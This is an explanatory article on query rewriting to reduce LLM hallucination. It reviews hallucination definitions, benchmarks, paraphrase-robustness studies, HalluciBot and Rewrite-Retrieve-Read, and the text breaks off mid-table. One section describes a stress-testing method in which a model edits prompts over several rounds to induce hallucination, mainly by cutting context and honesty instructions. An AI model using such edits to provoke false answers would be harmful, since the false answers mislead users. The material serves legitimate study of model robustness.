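# Query rewriting against LLM hallucination: fixed prompts, hand-written rules and learned rewriters

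## Where a rewritten question enters, and what it is meant to fix

Query rewriting is the practice of changing a user's question before a search engine or a language model acts on it. Search engines have corrected spellings and added synonyms for decades. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from a very large body of text to produce more text like it, and they can write a false answer as fluently as a true one. Many researchers hope that better-worded questions will lead to fewer false answers.

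Researchers disagree about how to reword a question. *QueryBandits for Hallucination Mitigation* (Cho, Watson and colleagues at JPMorgan AI Research, 2025) argues that earlier work mostly applied the same method to every question, regardless of its type.

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a fluent answer that is false or unsupported by the evidence given to the model. Researchers disagree about which of these two problems matters more.

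In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, so they check answers against real-world facts. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) checks answers against sources. It counts a claim as a hallucination when neither the model's training nor the documents in its context support the claim, and it treats bad search results, outdated training data and faulty arithmetic as separate faults. In one example, a model cited the real paper that introduced the question set SimpleQA, but said the questions covered time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires answers that do not change over time, so checking only that the paper existed would not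 have caught the error.

*HalluLens* (2025), an earlier benchmark, also separates hallucination from factuality. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) takes its reason for doing so from Augenstein and colleagues, who argue that checking factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, while checking support requires only the evidence the model was supposed to use. The two checks can disagree, because a model that repeats an outdated web page gives a supported but false answer, and one that ignores the page and answers from memory may be right without any support.

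A model can also abstain, or say that it does not know. An abstention doesn't help the user, but it is not a hallucination, because it is neither false nor unsupported. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Kalai and colleagues point out that on such a test, a model that always guesses when unsure will outrank an otherwise identical model that abstains. When Fan and colleagues asked several models short questions about artworks and research papers, the models abstained more readily on items the researchers had invented than on real but obscure ones.

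### How often leading models hallucinate

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs an ongoing test that counts wrong answers separately from abstentions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. In October 2026 the firm released a cleaned version, which removed questions that had become too easy or had been public (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

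Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 4%. The firm calculates this rate by dividing a model's wrong answers by all the questions the model failed to get right, including those it declined or answered in part. The 4% is therefore a share of Argon's failures and a poor measure of how many questions it can answer.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, with 68% of questions right, and a net score of 46. The net score runs from -100 to 100 and is zero when right and wrong answers are equal in number. If it is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as that scale suggests, Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. That would be roughly two thirds of the questions it did not get right, which would mean that even the most accurate model often guessed.

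Progress over the year has still been fast. When the test appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero. Gemini 4 Carbon now leads with a score of 54, and the cleaned question set is, if anything, a little harder than the original.

### Retrieval, and the two places a rewrite can act

The usual remedy for a gap in a model's knowledge is to let it look things up. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means answering with fetched documents placed in the model's input. Huang and Huang (2024), in *The Survey of Retrieval-Augmented Text Generation in Large Language Models*, describe the basic process in three steps:

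1. Indexing. The system splits a document collection into passages and stores them in searchable form, often as vectors, which are lists of numbers that put passages of similar meaning close together.
2. Retrieval. A program called the retriever compares the query with the index and ranks the passages, either by shared words or by the distance between vectors.
3. Generation. The system joins the question to the best passages and hands both to an LLM, the reader, which writes the answer.

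Web search works very well on easy material. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with web search on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in which about 3% of the reference answers are wrong. Their own, harder test uses three-turn conversations about law, research papers, medical guidelines and code, and requires the model to cite its sources. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at the time, hallucinated on this test at a rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. On the research questions, search cut the model's share of bad references from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of its claims still lacked support in the source it cited.

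A rewriter rewords the question, changing the text that goes to either the retriever or the reader. In one example of hallucination, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, with no web search, "What was the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation?" The chatbots gave three different titles, all wrong, and the years 2002, 2005 and 2007. The correct year is 2001.

If the question goes to a search engine, a rewriter might send "Adam Tauman Kalai PhD thesis" instead, because a library catalogue is likely to use the full name and the word "thesis". Huang and Huang expect rewriting to fix such vocabulary mismatches, as well as ambiguous phrasing. The reader may still see the original question, in which case the rewrite affects only which passages are retrieved. But if the rewriter is itself an LLM and hallucinates the year "2002" and adds it to the query, the search will favour the wrong documents.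 This is called query drift, when a rewrite departs from what the user asked.

Suppose there is no search, and the rewriter sends the reader "State the exact title of the doctoral dissertation that Adam Tauman Kalai wrote in computer science." The new wording clarifies which Kalai the user means and what form the answer should take. But it doesn't supply a document, so a model that never learned the title will probably guess again.

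Rewording a question for the reader is more likely to help when the question itself is the problem. *No One Size Fits All* (Cho, Watson and colleagues, 2026) opens with such a case. Asked how many integers lie between 6 and 74/5, GPT-4o answered 8. After a rewrite that spelled out the bounds, it answered 9, the answer marked correct in the dataset. But 74/5 is 14.8, so there are eight integers between the two, from 7 to 14, and nine only if 6 is counted. The rewrite was useful because it settled what the question meant, but calling the first answer a hallucination is a stretch, and it would hardly qualify as one under Fan and colleagues' definition.

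### The thesis, and the two claims inside it

Cho and colleagues criticize earlier work in a single sentence in each version of the JPMorgan paper. In 2025 they wrote that others relied on "raw prompting or manual heuristics", and in 2026 they changed "manual" to "static". In both versions, they object that earlier work did not use the "contextual signals" of the original question to guide the rewrite.

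The works they have in mind include Rewrite-Retrieve-Read, a pipeline by Ma and colleagues that puts a rewriter in front of a search engine, and three papers cited as examples of rule-based rewriting. One of the three, by Yongchao Chen and colleagues, is an odd fit because its title describes a method for optimising prompts in multi-step tasks. A larger mismatch is that Cho and colleagues' experiments send the rewritten question straight to GPT-4o, with no retrieval step. Their results therefore concern rewording for the model that answers the question, whereas Rewrite-Retrieve-Read rewords for the retriever. Findings about one do not necessarily apply to the other.

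A "static" rewrite applies the same instruction or rule to every question, for instance "paraphrase this question while keeping its meaning". An LLM following that instruction produces different text for each question, but the kind of change stays the same. Cho and colleagues want to vary the kind of change too, so they offer five options (paraphrase, simplify, disambiguate, expand, clarify terms) and use a contextual bandit, a program that learns from trial and reward which option suits which question.

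The thesis contains two claims, and evidence for one may not support the other. The first is that fixed rewrites fall short. This is almost bound to be true in a weak sense, because picking the best of five rewrites for each question, with the results known, can never do worse than using the same one throughout. The claim becomes interesting if the gap is large, or if a fixed rewrite does no better than the original question.

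The other claim is that choosing a rewrite based on signals helps. This requires that something visible before the model answers predicts which rewrite will work, and that a program can learn the connection. The claim could be false even if fixed rewrites fall well short. The cleanest test is to give two learners the same five rewrites and the same rewards, but show only one of them the question's features. If the learner without features also beats the fixed prompts, its gain over them comes from feedback rather than the signals.

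### Four kinds of contextual signal

Authors use "context" for quite different things. A system that decides how to rewrite a question can draw on any of these:

- The wording of the question. Cho and colleagues use an LLM to tag each question for 17 yes-or-no features, among them pronouns that refer back to something, negation, superlatives, rare words and a need for specialist knowledge.
- The dialogue before it. "When did it open?" is hopeless as a search query, but the previous turn may have named a museum.
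- The document collection. If a hospital's files say "myocardial infarction", a rewriter that knows this can replace "heart attack" before searching.
- The state of the answering model. Kalai and colleagues cite work showing that a model's internal activations carry information about how accurate and how uncertain it is. A system could leave the question alone when the model seems sure.

Cho and colleagues condition only on the question's wording. A rewriter that reads the dialogue or consults the documents adapts to each case, so calling it static is not really accurate, but its success would not be evidence that the 17 features are useful. The term "context" adds confusion because it also commonly means everything in a model's input, including retrieved passages.

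### What the scores measure

Most studies of rewriting score a system by comparing its answer to each question with a reference answer. Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to the reference after normalisation, which usually means ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer.

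Suppose the reference answer is "14 March 2001". The answer "It was on 14 March 2001" is true, with a precision of 3/6 and a recall of 3/3, so its F1 is 0.67. The answer "14 March 2002" is false, but its precision and recall are both 2/3, so its F1 is also 0.67. Exact match gives both answers zero. Neither metric distinguishes the hallucination from the correct answer here, and neither measures whether any document supports the date.

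The hit ratio instead measures the search, as the share of questions for which the retrieved text contains the reference answer. A rewrite that raises it has probably improved the search, but the reader may not use the passage, and a short answer such as a year can appear in an unrelated passage.

Many researchers now use another LLM as a judge. Unlike string matching, an LLM judge can recognise a correct answer in unfamiliar words, but its reliability depends on the task. Fan and colleagues compared theirs with two human annotators on more than 120 claims. The judge agreed with the humans 97.0% of the time on whether a cited source was real, and 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. A judge given only the question and a reference answer, which is the more common setup, cannot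 assess support.

Cho and colleagues blend three of these ideas into a single reward between 0 and 1:

reward = 0.6 × judge + 0.3 × string similarity + 0.1 × BLEU-1

The judge, a version of GPT-4o, gives 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. BLEU-1 is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference. The paper defines hallucination as inaccuracy relative to the model's understanding of the question and the reference context, but measures it as a low reward. The reward is a good measure of correctness. On 1,000 answers with human labels, it had an ROC-AUC of 0.973, meaning that a randomly chosen right answer would outscore a randomly chosen wrong one about 97% of the time. Other judge models agreed on roughly 90% of the labels, though they and the model under test all came from OpenAI.

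Abstaining gets a reward close to zero, because "I don't know" shares no words with most reference answers. The false answer "14 March 2002" overlaps with the reference, so it can receive much of the 0.4 of the reward that does not depend on the judge.

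## How much the wording of a question changes the answer

Rewriting a question can reduce errors only if its wording caused some of them. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that wording matters. In a 2019 experiment, Gan and Ng paraphrased the questions of a reading test, and accuracy fell substantially. Sclar and colleagues changed accuracy by up to 76 points by altering only a prompt's formatting.

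An LLM normally picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently on a second try. If it gets a question wrong and a reworded version right, the new wording may not be the reason. A fair test requires asking the original question as many times as the reworded ones.

### Six wordings against six repeats

*Is There No Such Thing As A Bad Question?* (Watson, Cho and Srishankar, 2024) tested how rewording a question changes GPT-3.5's answers, using 369,837 questions from 13 public datasets. Some questions came with a passage that contained the answer, some with a list of options, and more than half with neither. GPT-3.5 rewrote each question in five "radically different ways", then answered the original and the five rewordings once each. In a control run, it answered the original question six times. A string-matching program marked all the answers against reference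 answers.

| | Original asked six times | Original plus five rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 67.9% | 63.9% |
| Most common answer is right | 68.7% | 67.4% |
| All six answers are right | 56.4% | 44.3% |
| At least one answer is right | 78.3% | 79.4% |

Rewording lowered average accuracy by four points. The average loss from a single rewording is a little larger, because the 63.9% includes the original wording, which scored 68.6% in that run. The five rewordings alone average (6 × 63.9 − 68.6) / 5 = 63.0%, or 5.6 points below the original. The loss is between five and six points whether the questions came with a passage, with options or with neither.

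Part of this loss is query drift, where a rewording asks for something different from the original. The rewordings scored higher than the originals on an automatic test of how well formed a question is (0.87 against 0.77), but some of them had drifted. One science question asked what breaks down decaying plants in moist forests. A rewording asked what type of forest such organisms live in, which gives away the original answer and asks for a different one. GPT-3.5 may also have been trained on the original wording, which would give the originals an unfair advantage.

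The bottom row of the table shows that nearly all of the benefit of using six wordings came from having six tries. Asking six times with the same wording raised the share of questions with at least one right answer from 68.0% to 78.3%, a gain of 10.3 points. Using six different wordings raised it from 68.6% to 79.4%, a gain of 10.8 points.

Even the remaining half point is doubtful, because the two runs had different starting scores. With a passage supplied, GPT-3.5 scored 89.8% on its first answer to the original question in one run and 92.1% in the other. Chance should move a score on about 86,000 questions by only one or two tenths of a point, so something else must have differed between the runs. The starting scores were much closer on questions with neither passage nor options, at 56.2% and 55.9%. On those questions, six repeats of the same wording produced at least one right answer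 67.4% of the time, and six different wordings did so 67.3% of the time.

Wording did affect GPT-3.5's answers. When asked each question six times, it gave a mix of right and wrong answers on 22% of questions if the text stayed the same, and on 35% if the text varied. Almost all of the increase came from questions it would otherwise have answered correctly all six times, so random rewording mostly introduced errors and rarely corrected them.

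A rewriter that can identify which wording will help could still do better than a random one, but its makers need to show this by comparing it with repeated asking as well as with a single answer. A user without an answer key can't tell which of six answers is right. Taking the most common one gained only 0.7 points over a single answer when the question was repeated, and lost 1.2 points when it was reworded.

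### Predicting errors before the model answers

Watson, Cho and Srishankar used the reworded run to train HalluciBot, a program that estimates from a question's text whether GPT-3.5 will get it wrong. They labelled a question "hallucinatory" if any of its six answers was wrong. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model that classifies text, to predict the label from the original question and a tag saying whether a passage or options would accompany it. HalluciBot doesn't need an answer from GPT-3.5, so it can screen questions with little computation.

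HalluciBot was right on 69.5% of the test questions. A program that labelled every question "hallucinatory" would have been right on 59.3%, the share that carried that label. On F1, which balances the share of risky questions caught against the share of alarms that were justified, HalluciBot scored 76.0% and the simple program would have scored 74.4%. HalluciBot caught 82.6% of the risky questions, but its precision implies that it also flagged about half of the safe ones.

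The labels also limit what HalluciBot can have learned about wording. Each question had one label, based on all six of its versions, and HalluciBot trained only on the original text, so its training data never included two wordings of the same question with different labels. A question about an obscure battle is risky however the user phrases it, so a classifier can do fairly well by recognising the topic.

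HalluciBot gives different scores to different wordings of a question. It put the risk of hallucination at 25.8% for a question about what measures Frederick took to keep Silesia safe during his invasion of Saxony, and at 87.3% for a version about the ways he safeguarded Silesia while conquering Saxony. These are nearly the same question, and nothing in HalluciBot's training would have taught it which version GPT-3.5 answers better.

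### What HalluciBot's rewriting results measure

Watson and colleagues then used HalluciBot to guide rewriting. GPT-3.5 used five strategies to rewrite about 11,200 test questions that HalluciBot had flagged. Some of the strategies used a second version of HalluciBot that also predicts whether the six answers would agree.

| Strategy | HalluciBot now calls the question safe | Multiple choice: any of five answers right |
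|---|---|---|
| Plain rewrite | 14.8% | 92.9% |
| Rewrite after seeing HalluciBot's verdict | 30.2% | 94.3% |
| Best-scoring of several such rewrites | 50.6% | 95.2% |
| Rewrite after seeing the verdict and predicted agreement | 31.9% | 90.2% |
| Best-scoring of several such rewrites | 51.4% | 95.7% |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 30.2% and 50.6% from rewriting and ranking, while its introduction reports 31.9% and 51.4%. The higher figures come from the version that predicts agreement.

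These four percentages measure how often HalluciBot's verdict changed after the rewrite, not whether answers improved. If a system generates several rewrites and keeps the one HalluciBot scores best, more of the kept rewrites will get a favorable verdict, even if the scores are unrelated to the truth.

The 95.7% in the abstract is based on answers, but only to multiple-choice questions, and it counts a question as correct if any of five answers matches the reference. A deployed system has no reference, so it couldn't pick out the matching answer. Even five random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 76% of the time. Plain rewriting reached 92.9% without HalluciBot's feedback, so the feedback accounts for at most 2.8 points, and one of the strategies that used it did worse than plain rewriting.

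The comparison also lacks a baseline with the original, unrewritten questions. In the earlier experiment, at least one of six wordings produced a right answer on 91.6% of all multiple-choice questions, with no guidance. The flagged questions are probably harder than average, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the 95.7% comes from counting the best of several tries.

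HalluciBot classified flagged questions as safe most often when the tag said that a passage would accompany them. This happened for 60.0% of the 948 flagged questions that came with neither passage nor options, whereas rewriting alone changed the classification of 9.7%. GPT-3.5 also answered more accurately with a passage. On the training questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, it got 91.9% right with the passage and 32.9% without it. That gap is about ten times the average loss in accuracy from rewording a question.

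### Checked rewordings on newer models

GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and the rewordings in that experiment were loose. Faghih and colleagues used much stricter paraphrases to test 13 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family. GPT-4.1-mini wrote each paraphrase and then judged whether it asked for exactly the same information as the original. A second program checked that each version logically implied the other. People also compared about 1,250 pairs, and their judgments matched the automatic check on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset.

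Average accuracy changed only a little. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 fell from 38.3% with the original wording to 37.4% across all wordings, and GPT-4o fell from 19.8% to 17.4%. Losses were more consistent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, where every model lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points. But people disagreed with the automatic check on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs, so changes in meaning may explain some of that loss.

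Rewording a question can change many individual results in both directions while barely affecting average accuracy. When the researchers took the most common result across all the wordings of each question, GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA rose by only 0.1 points, but the result differed from that for the original wording on 13.9% of the questions. Across all models and datasets, the share reached 23%. A result can be right, wrong or an abstention, so not all of these changes turn a true answer into a false one. Results changed less for larger models and for models that reasoned at length before answering.

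Faghih and colleagues also found that models often answered at least one rewording correctly after failing on the original question. Counting those answers would have raised a model's accuracy by 30 percentage points in some cases. They take this as a sign that the model has the knowledge but doesn't retrieve it reliably. They may well be right, but the result doesn't show that rewording is the best way to retrieve it. They switched off random sampling, so repeating the same question should have produced the same answer. With sampling on, GPT-3.5 recovered about as many right answers from repeats as from rewordings. Faghih and colleagues caution that their results are not directly comparable with repeated sampling.

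They then tried to apply the finding with a single prompt. It told each model to paraphrase the question several times, use the paraphrases to understand it better, and give one final answer. It also told the model to say when it did not know. The table shows the results on SimpleQA for four of the seven models.

| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Abstained, before and after |
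|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% |

Faghih and colleagues count this as an improvement for six of the seven models, because six gave more right answers. But five of those six also hallucinated more, with wrong answers rising by at least seven percentage points. GPT-3.5 gave three more right answers per hundred questions and nearly 29 more wrong ones, because it stopped abstaining. Wrong answers stayed level in GPT-4.1 and fell only in GPT-4o, the one model that lost accuracy.

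There is less evidence on more recent models. In *Brittlebench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as openly available models when the testers altered individual words or added context, though padding the prompt hurt it less. GPT-5 had the largest losses, but it ran with minimal reasoning. The benchmark also reports the worst result in each group of alterations, which makes any model look fragile.

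*PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether models misuse what they remember about a user, includes a small check on 50 reworded cases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate fell from 36% to 34%, a difference of one case, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 68% to 76%, a difference of four. Faghih and colleagues also found stable totals like these, which can hide individual answers changing in both directions.

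Changing the text around a question can change a model's answer even when the question stays the same. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found questions that three small open models answered correctly six times out of six, then changed the surrounding prompt. Between 3.7% and 13.9% of the answers became wrong, depending on the model, dataset and prompt.

Asking for honesty did not prevent wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate. The instruction may not be the only cause, because the new prompts also contained one worked example instead of three. The error could also be chance, since a model can answer a question correctly six times and still get it wrong the seventh time.

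### Features that go with wrong answers

In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) examined what the worse wordings have in common. They tagged the same number of questions, 369,837, for 17 yes-or-no features much like those that Cho and colleagues feed to their bandit. They classed a question as safe if none of its six paraphrases led to a wrong answer, borderline if one to three did, and risky if four or more did. They then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature changes the odds of a question falling into a riskier class.

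Vague questions had 2.4 times the odds of producing a hallucination that specific ones had. "Tell me about Tesla" is vague because it might concern the company, a car or the inventor. Tangled clauses multiplied the odds by 1.8, negation by 1.4, and pronouns and other words that refer back to something by 1.2. Rare words and superlatives, which can confuse human readers, had little effect. Being answerable cut a question's odds to a third, the largest reduction from any feature.

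These are correlations, and several of them probably have little to do with wording. Answerability is defined partly by whether the supplied passage or dataset contains a verifiable answer, and rewriting the question can't change that. Longer texts were also linked to fewer errors, but the researchers counted the passage as part of the length, and questions with a passage are much easier. Vagueness is the most plausible target for a rewriter. Its link with errors held up when Watson and colleagues compared otherwise similar questions, but they did not rewrite any questions to see if the errors went away. A rewriter that makes "Tell me about Tesla" specific also has to guess which Tesla the user meant.

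The study may not have tested a newer model either. It lists GPT-4o as the model that answered the questions, but its results almost exactly match HalluciBot's results for GPT-3.5. For questions with a passage, it reports 69.0% safe, 23.0% borderline and 8.0% risky, and HalluciBot's counts give identical figures when grouped the same way. For questions with neither passage nor options, the two risky shares are 44.5% and 44.7%. Two models of such different ability are unlikely to produce such similar results, so the newer study probably reuses the old answers. The link between these features and errors in current models therefore remains largely untested.

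### Rewrites that induce hallucination

A rewrite can also make a question more likely to cause hallucination. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*. They started with 500 prompts, each with a source text. Mistral-7B, a small open model, answered each prompt, and a Llama model scored the answer for hallucination from 0 to 100. A second copy of Mistral-7B then edited the prompt to raise the score. The researchers repeated this for up to five rounds and kept the edit that led to the highest score.

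The average score rose from 25 to 82 when the goal was to make the model add claims that the source did not support, and from 29 to 79 when the goal was to make it misread or reason incorrectly. Some of this increase would have happened without any editing, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to exceed the first. In a simpler test that avoids this problem, Mistral-7B edited 100 new prompts once for each goal, without seeing any answers or scores. The score rose for 78 of the 200 edited prompts.

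The edits did harm mostly by removing material from the prompt. In the simpler test, 83.5% of them cut context and 79.5% cut instructions, such as those to avoid unsupported claims or to admit when the evidence was insufficient. A rewriter meant to help could make the same cuts if told to shorten or simplify the prompt.

Only 72 edits in the main experiments (0.42%) explicitly asked for unsupported detail. One of them changed a prompt about Mississippi's role in a historical text into a request to elaborate on the state's secession and its place in the Confederacy, which went beyond what the text said. The true share is probably higher, because Lee and colleagues list an edit as an example of cutting context even though it told the model to "add any relevant details that you think are important" when summarising a news story.

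Many of the edited prompts were no longer fair questions. An expert checked 50 and found that the source could still answer 43, but only 35 of those asked for nothing beyond it. A stricter automatic check passed 219 of the full set of 1,000. The model still made unsupported claims in response to 89 of the 219, or 41%, compared with 58% for the full set. Without the same count for the original prompts, it's hard to say how many of the 89 failures the editing caused. Lee and colleagues also say that these are hostile tests and do not show how often models hallucinate in ordinary use.

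Their results suggest that it may be difficult to build one rewriter for every model. They took 200 of the edited prompts, all aimed at Mistral-7B, and gave them to four other models. Each of the five models produced a score of at least 80 on between 107 and 114 of the prompts, so the set was about equally hard for all of them, but they failed on different prompts. The correlation between any two models' scores was between 0.04 and 0.19, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the prompts, and only 20 prompts reached 80 on all five models.

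Simhi and colleagues saw a similar pattern with much milder prompts. Among questions that two models could both answer, the sets that each model got wrong overlapped by only 9% to 16%. A rewriter that has learned to avoid one model's mistakes may therefore be of little use with another.

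## Rewrite-Retrieve-Read, step by step

*Query Rewriting for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Ma, Gong and colleagues, 2023) introduced Rewrite-Retrieve-Read. The method changes the text sent to a search engine, whereas most of the experiments so far changed the text that the answering model reads. The model still answers the question the user typed.

Developers at that time could use the strongest LLMs only by sending them text and getting text back. They couldn't retrain ChatGPT to make better use of search results, and they couldn't retrain Bing either. Some researchers had trained their own retriever to suit a fixed reader, and others had let the reader call the retriever several times before answering. Ma and colleagues worked on the query instead, arguing that there is always a gap between the wording of a question and the knowledge a system needs to find.

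### The three steps

The pipeline takes a question, x, and produces an answer, which a program then compares with the reference answer, y.

1. Rewrite. The rewriter turns x into a search query. It can also write several queries, or none.
2. Retrieve. Bing receives the query and returns web pages, and the system keeps some of their text.
3. Read. A frozen LLM, meaning one whose parameters nobody changes, receives the kept text followed by the original question x, and writes the answer.

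Most tests used ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) as the reader, and some of the others used Vicuna-13B, an open model. Because the reader receives x again in the last step, query drift does less damage than when a rewording replaces the question.

Ma and colleagues kept text from the web pages in two ways. The simpler way was to join the snippets that Bing shows on its results page. The other was to download the pages and rank their paragraphs with BM25, a standard formula that scores a passage by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. With BM25, the query affects both which pages Bing returns and which paragraphs are kept.

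### A film question, worked through

The simplest rewriter is ChatGPT with a prompt. For questions without answer options, the prompt includes an instruction to think step by step and list the searches needed, separated by semicolons. One to three worked examples come first and are the same for every question. For multiple-choice questions, the prompt is just a request for a better web search query.

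One of the test sets, HotpotQA, contains questions that require facts from more than one page. In one, the user wants to know which 2017 film stars Lady Mary-Gaye Curzon's youngest daughter alongside Douglas Smith and Lucien Laviscount. A person might look up Curzon's children, find that the youngest daughter is the actress Cressida Bonas, and go through her films until they reached *The Bye Bye Man*.

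Bing's results for the original question did not contain the answer, and the reader answered incorrectly. ChatGPT's rewrite split the question into two searches, "the youngest daughter of Lady Mary-Gaye Curzon" and "2017 film stars Douglas Smith and Lucien Laviscount". These searches retrieved text containing the answer, and the reader answered correctly.

The second search probably contributed most to finding the film. It includes the year and two of the actors, so it can lead to the film whoever the daughter is. In their commentary, Ma and colleagues write that the search found an actress called Charlotte Calthorpe, but Curzon has no daughter of that name.

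The trained rewriter, described below, produced the single query "Lady Mary-Gaye Curzon youngest daughter 2017 film with Douglas Smith and Lucien Laviscount". This query kept all the facts but was no longer phrased as a question, and it also led to the right answer.

In another example, the question was which film from 2000 features the song "All Star". ChatGPT's rewrite, *movie "All Star" 2000*, failed, while the trained rewriter's query, *2000 movie "All Star" song*, succeeded. Ma and colleagues blame a misreading of the number 2000. The missing word "song" seems at least as likely a cause, because without it the query looks like a search for a film called *All Star*.

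### Training a small rewriter

ChatGPT had not learned which queries work well with Bing, and Ma and colleagues had no access to its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They therefore trained a much smaller model, T5-large, with 770 million parameters, to do the rewriting.

T5 had never learned to write search queries, so the researchers first trained it to reproduce rewrites by ChatGPT. ChatGPT rewrote the questions in the training sets, and the researchers kept only the rewrites that led the reader to a correct answer. This left 37,500 of 90,400 questions for HotpotQA, 8,600 of 19,400 for AmbigNQ and 6,000 of 13,000 for PopQA.

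This filter is a weak test of a rewrite. It kept 41% to 46% of the questions, and on the test sets ChatGPT could answer 32% to 42% without search. Many of the kept rewrites probably belong to questions that ChatGPT would have got right anyway, so some may be poor queries.

After this warm-up, T5 was only a modest rewriter, and Ma and colleagues then trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its own attempts. T5 writes a query one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When the query is complete, Bing searches, the reader answers, and T5 receives a reward based on the result. This stage of training includes no examples of ideal queries.

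The training algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which makes a token more likely if it led to a better reward than expected and less likely if it led to a worse one. A second network learns to predict the reward, and the difference between the actual and predicted reward gives the token's advantage, A. If k is the token's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximises the average of

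min(k × A, clip(k, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" holds k within the stated range. Suppose a token had a probability of 10% and turned out well. With ε at 0.2, a common setting, PPO gains nothing by raising the probability above 12% in that round. This stops one lucky search from changing the rewriter too much.

### What the reward pays for

For the three sets of open questions, the reward is

reward = EM + λ₁ × F1 + λ₂ × Hit − β × KL

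For a single answer, EM is 1 or 0, and F1 ranges from 0 to 1. Hit is 1 if the retrieved text contains the reference answer and −1 if it doesn't. Ma and colleagues set both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, to 1.

KL, or Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the rewriter's token probabilities have moved from those it had after the warm-up. Subtracting it discourages T5 from producing strange text that happens to score well.

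In the film example, if the search returns a page that names *The Bye Bye Man* and the reader gives that title, the reward before the KL penalty is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If no page names the film and the reader gives an unrelated title, the reward is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The other two combinations give rewards between these two values.

| Retrieved text contains the answer | Reader's answer | EM | F1 | Hit | Reward before KL |
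|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Yes | Wrong, no shared words | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No | Right | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| No | Wrong, no shared words | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The KL penalty barely changes these numbers at first. Its weight β starts at 0.001 and the target KL is about 0.2, so the penalty at the target is about 0.0002. If KL goes above or below the target, β rises or falls by at most 2% per update.

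The two middle rows have the same reward but very different results. In one, the reader had the evidence and gave a false answer. In the other, it gave a true answer that the retrieved text did not support. A system built to prevent hallucination would need to distinguish these cases. An abstention also gets no more reward than a wrong answer, and less than a wrong answer that shares words with the reference. The reader is frozen, so it can't learn to guess from this, but the rewriter might learn to retrieve text that leads the reader to guess more often.

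For multiple-choice questions the reward was simpler, with EM as its only measure of success.

### How many more questions it got right

Ma and colleagues tested their method on open questions from three datasets. HotpotQA's questions require information from more than one page. AmbigNQ is a version of Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, in which annotators split ambiguous questions into several specific ones. PopQA includes many questions about obscure subjects. ChatGPT was the reader throughout, and the table shows exact-match scores.

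| | HotpotQA | AmbigNQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | about 7,400 | 1,000 | 714 |
| No search | 32.36% | 42.10% | 41.94% |
| Search with the original question | 30.47% | 45.80% | 43.20% |
| Search with the prompted rewriter | 32.80% | 46.40% | 46.00% |
| Search with the trained rewriter | 34.38% | 47.80% | 45.72% |

On HotpotQA, ChatGPT did worse with search results for the original question than with no search. The prompted rewriter scored 2.3 points higher than searching with the original question but only 0.4 points higher than ChatGPT without search, so it did little more than make up the loss. The trained rewriter scored two points higher than ChatGPT without search. This is the most reliable of the gains because the HotpotQA test set is by far the largest.

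The prompted rewriter added only six right answers on AmbigNQ, and the trained one added 20. The gains may be small partly because the annotators had already removed much of the ambiguity a rewriter could have cleared up. On PopQA the two rewriters differed by two questions, which is a negligible difference. Ma and colleagues give no error margins, and chance could easily move a score by a point or so on tests of this size.

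They also used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and grouped its subjects into four categories.

| Reader and method | Humanities | STEM | Other | Social sciences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no search | 75.6% | 58.8% | 69.0% | 71.6% |
| ChatGPT, original question | 76.7% | 63.3% | 70.0% | 78.2% |
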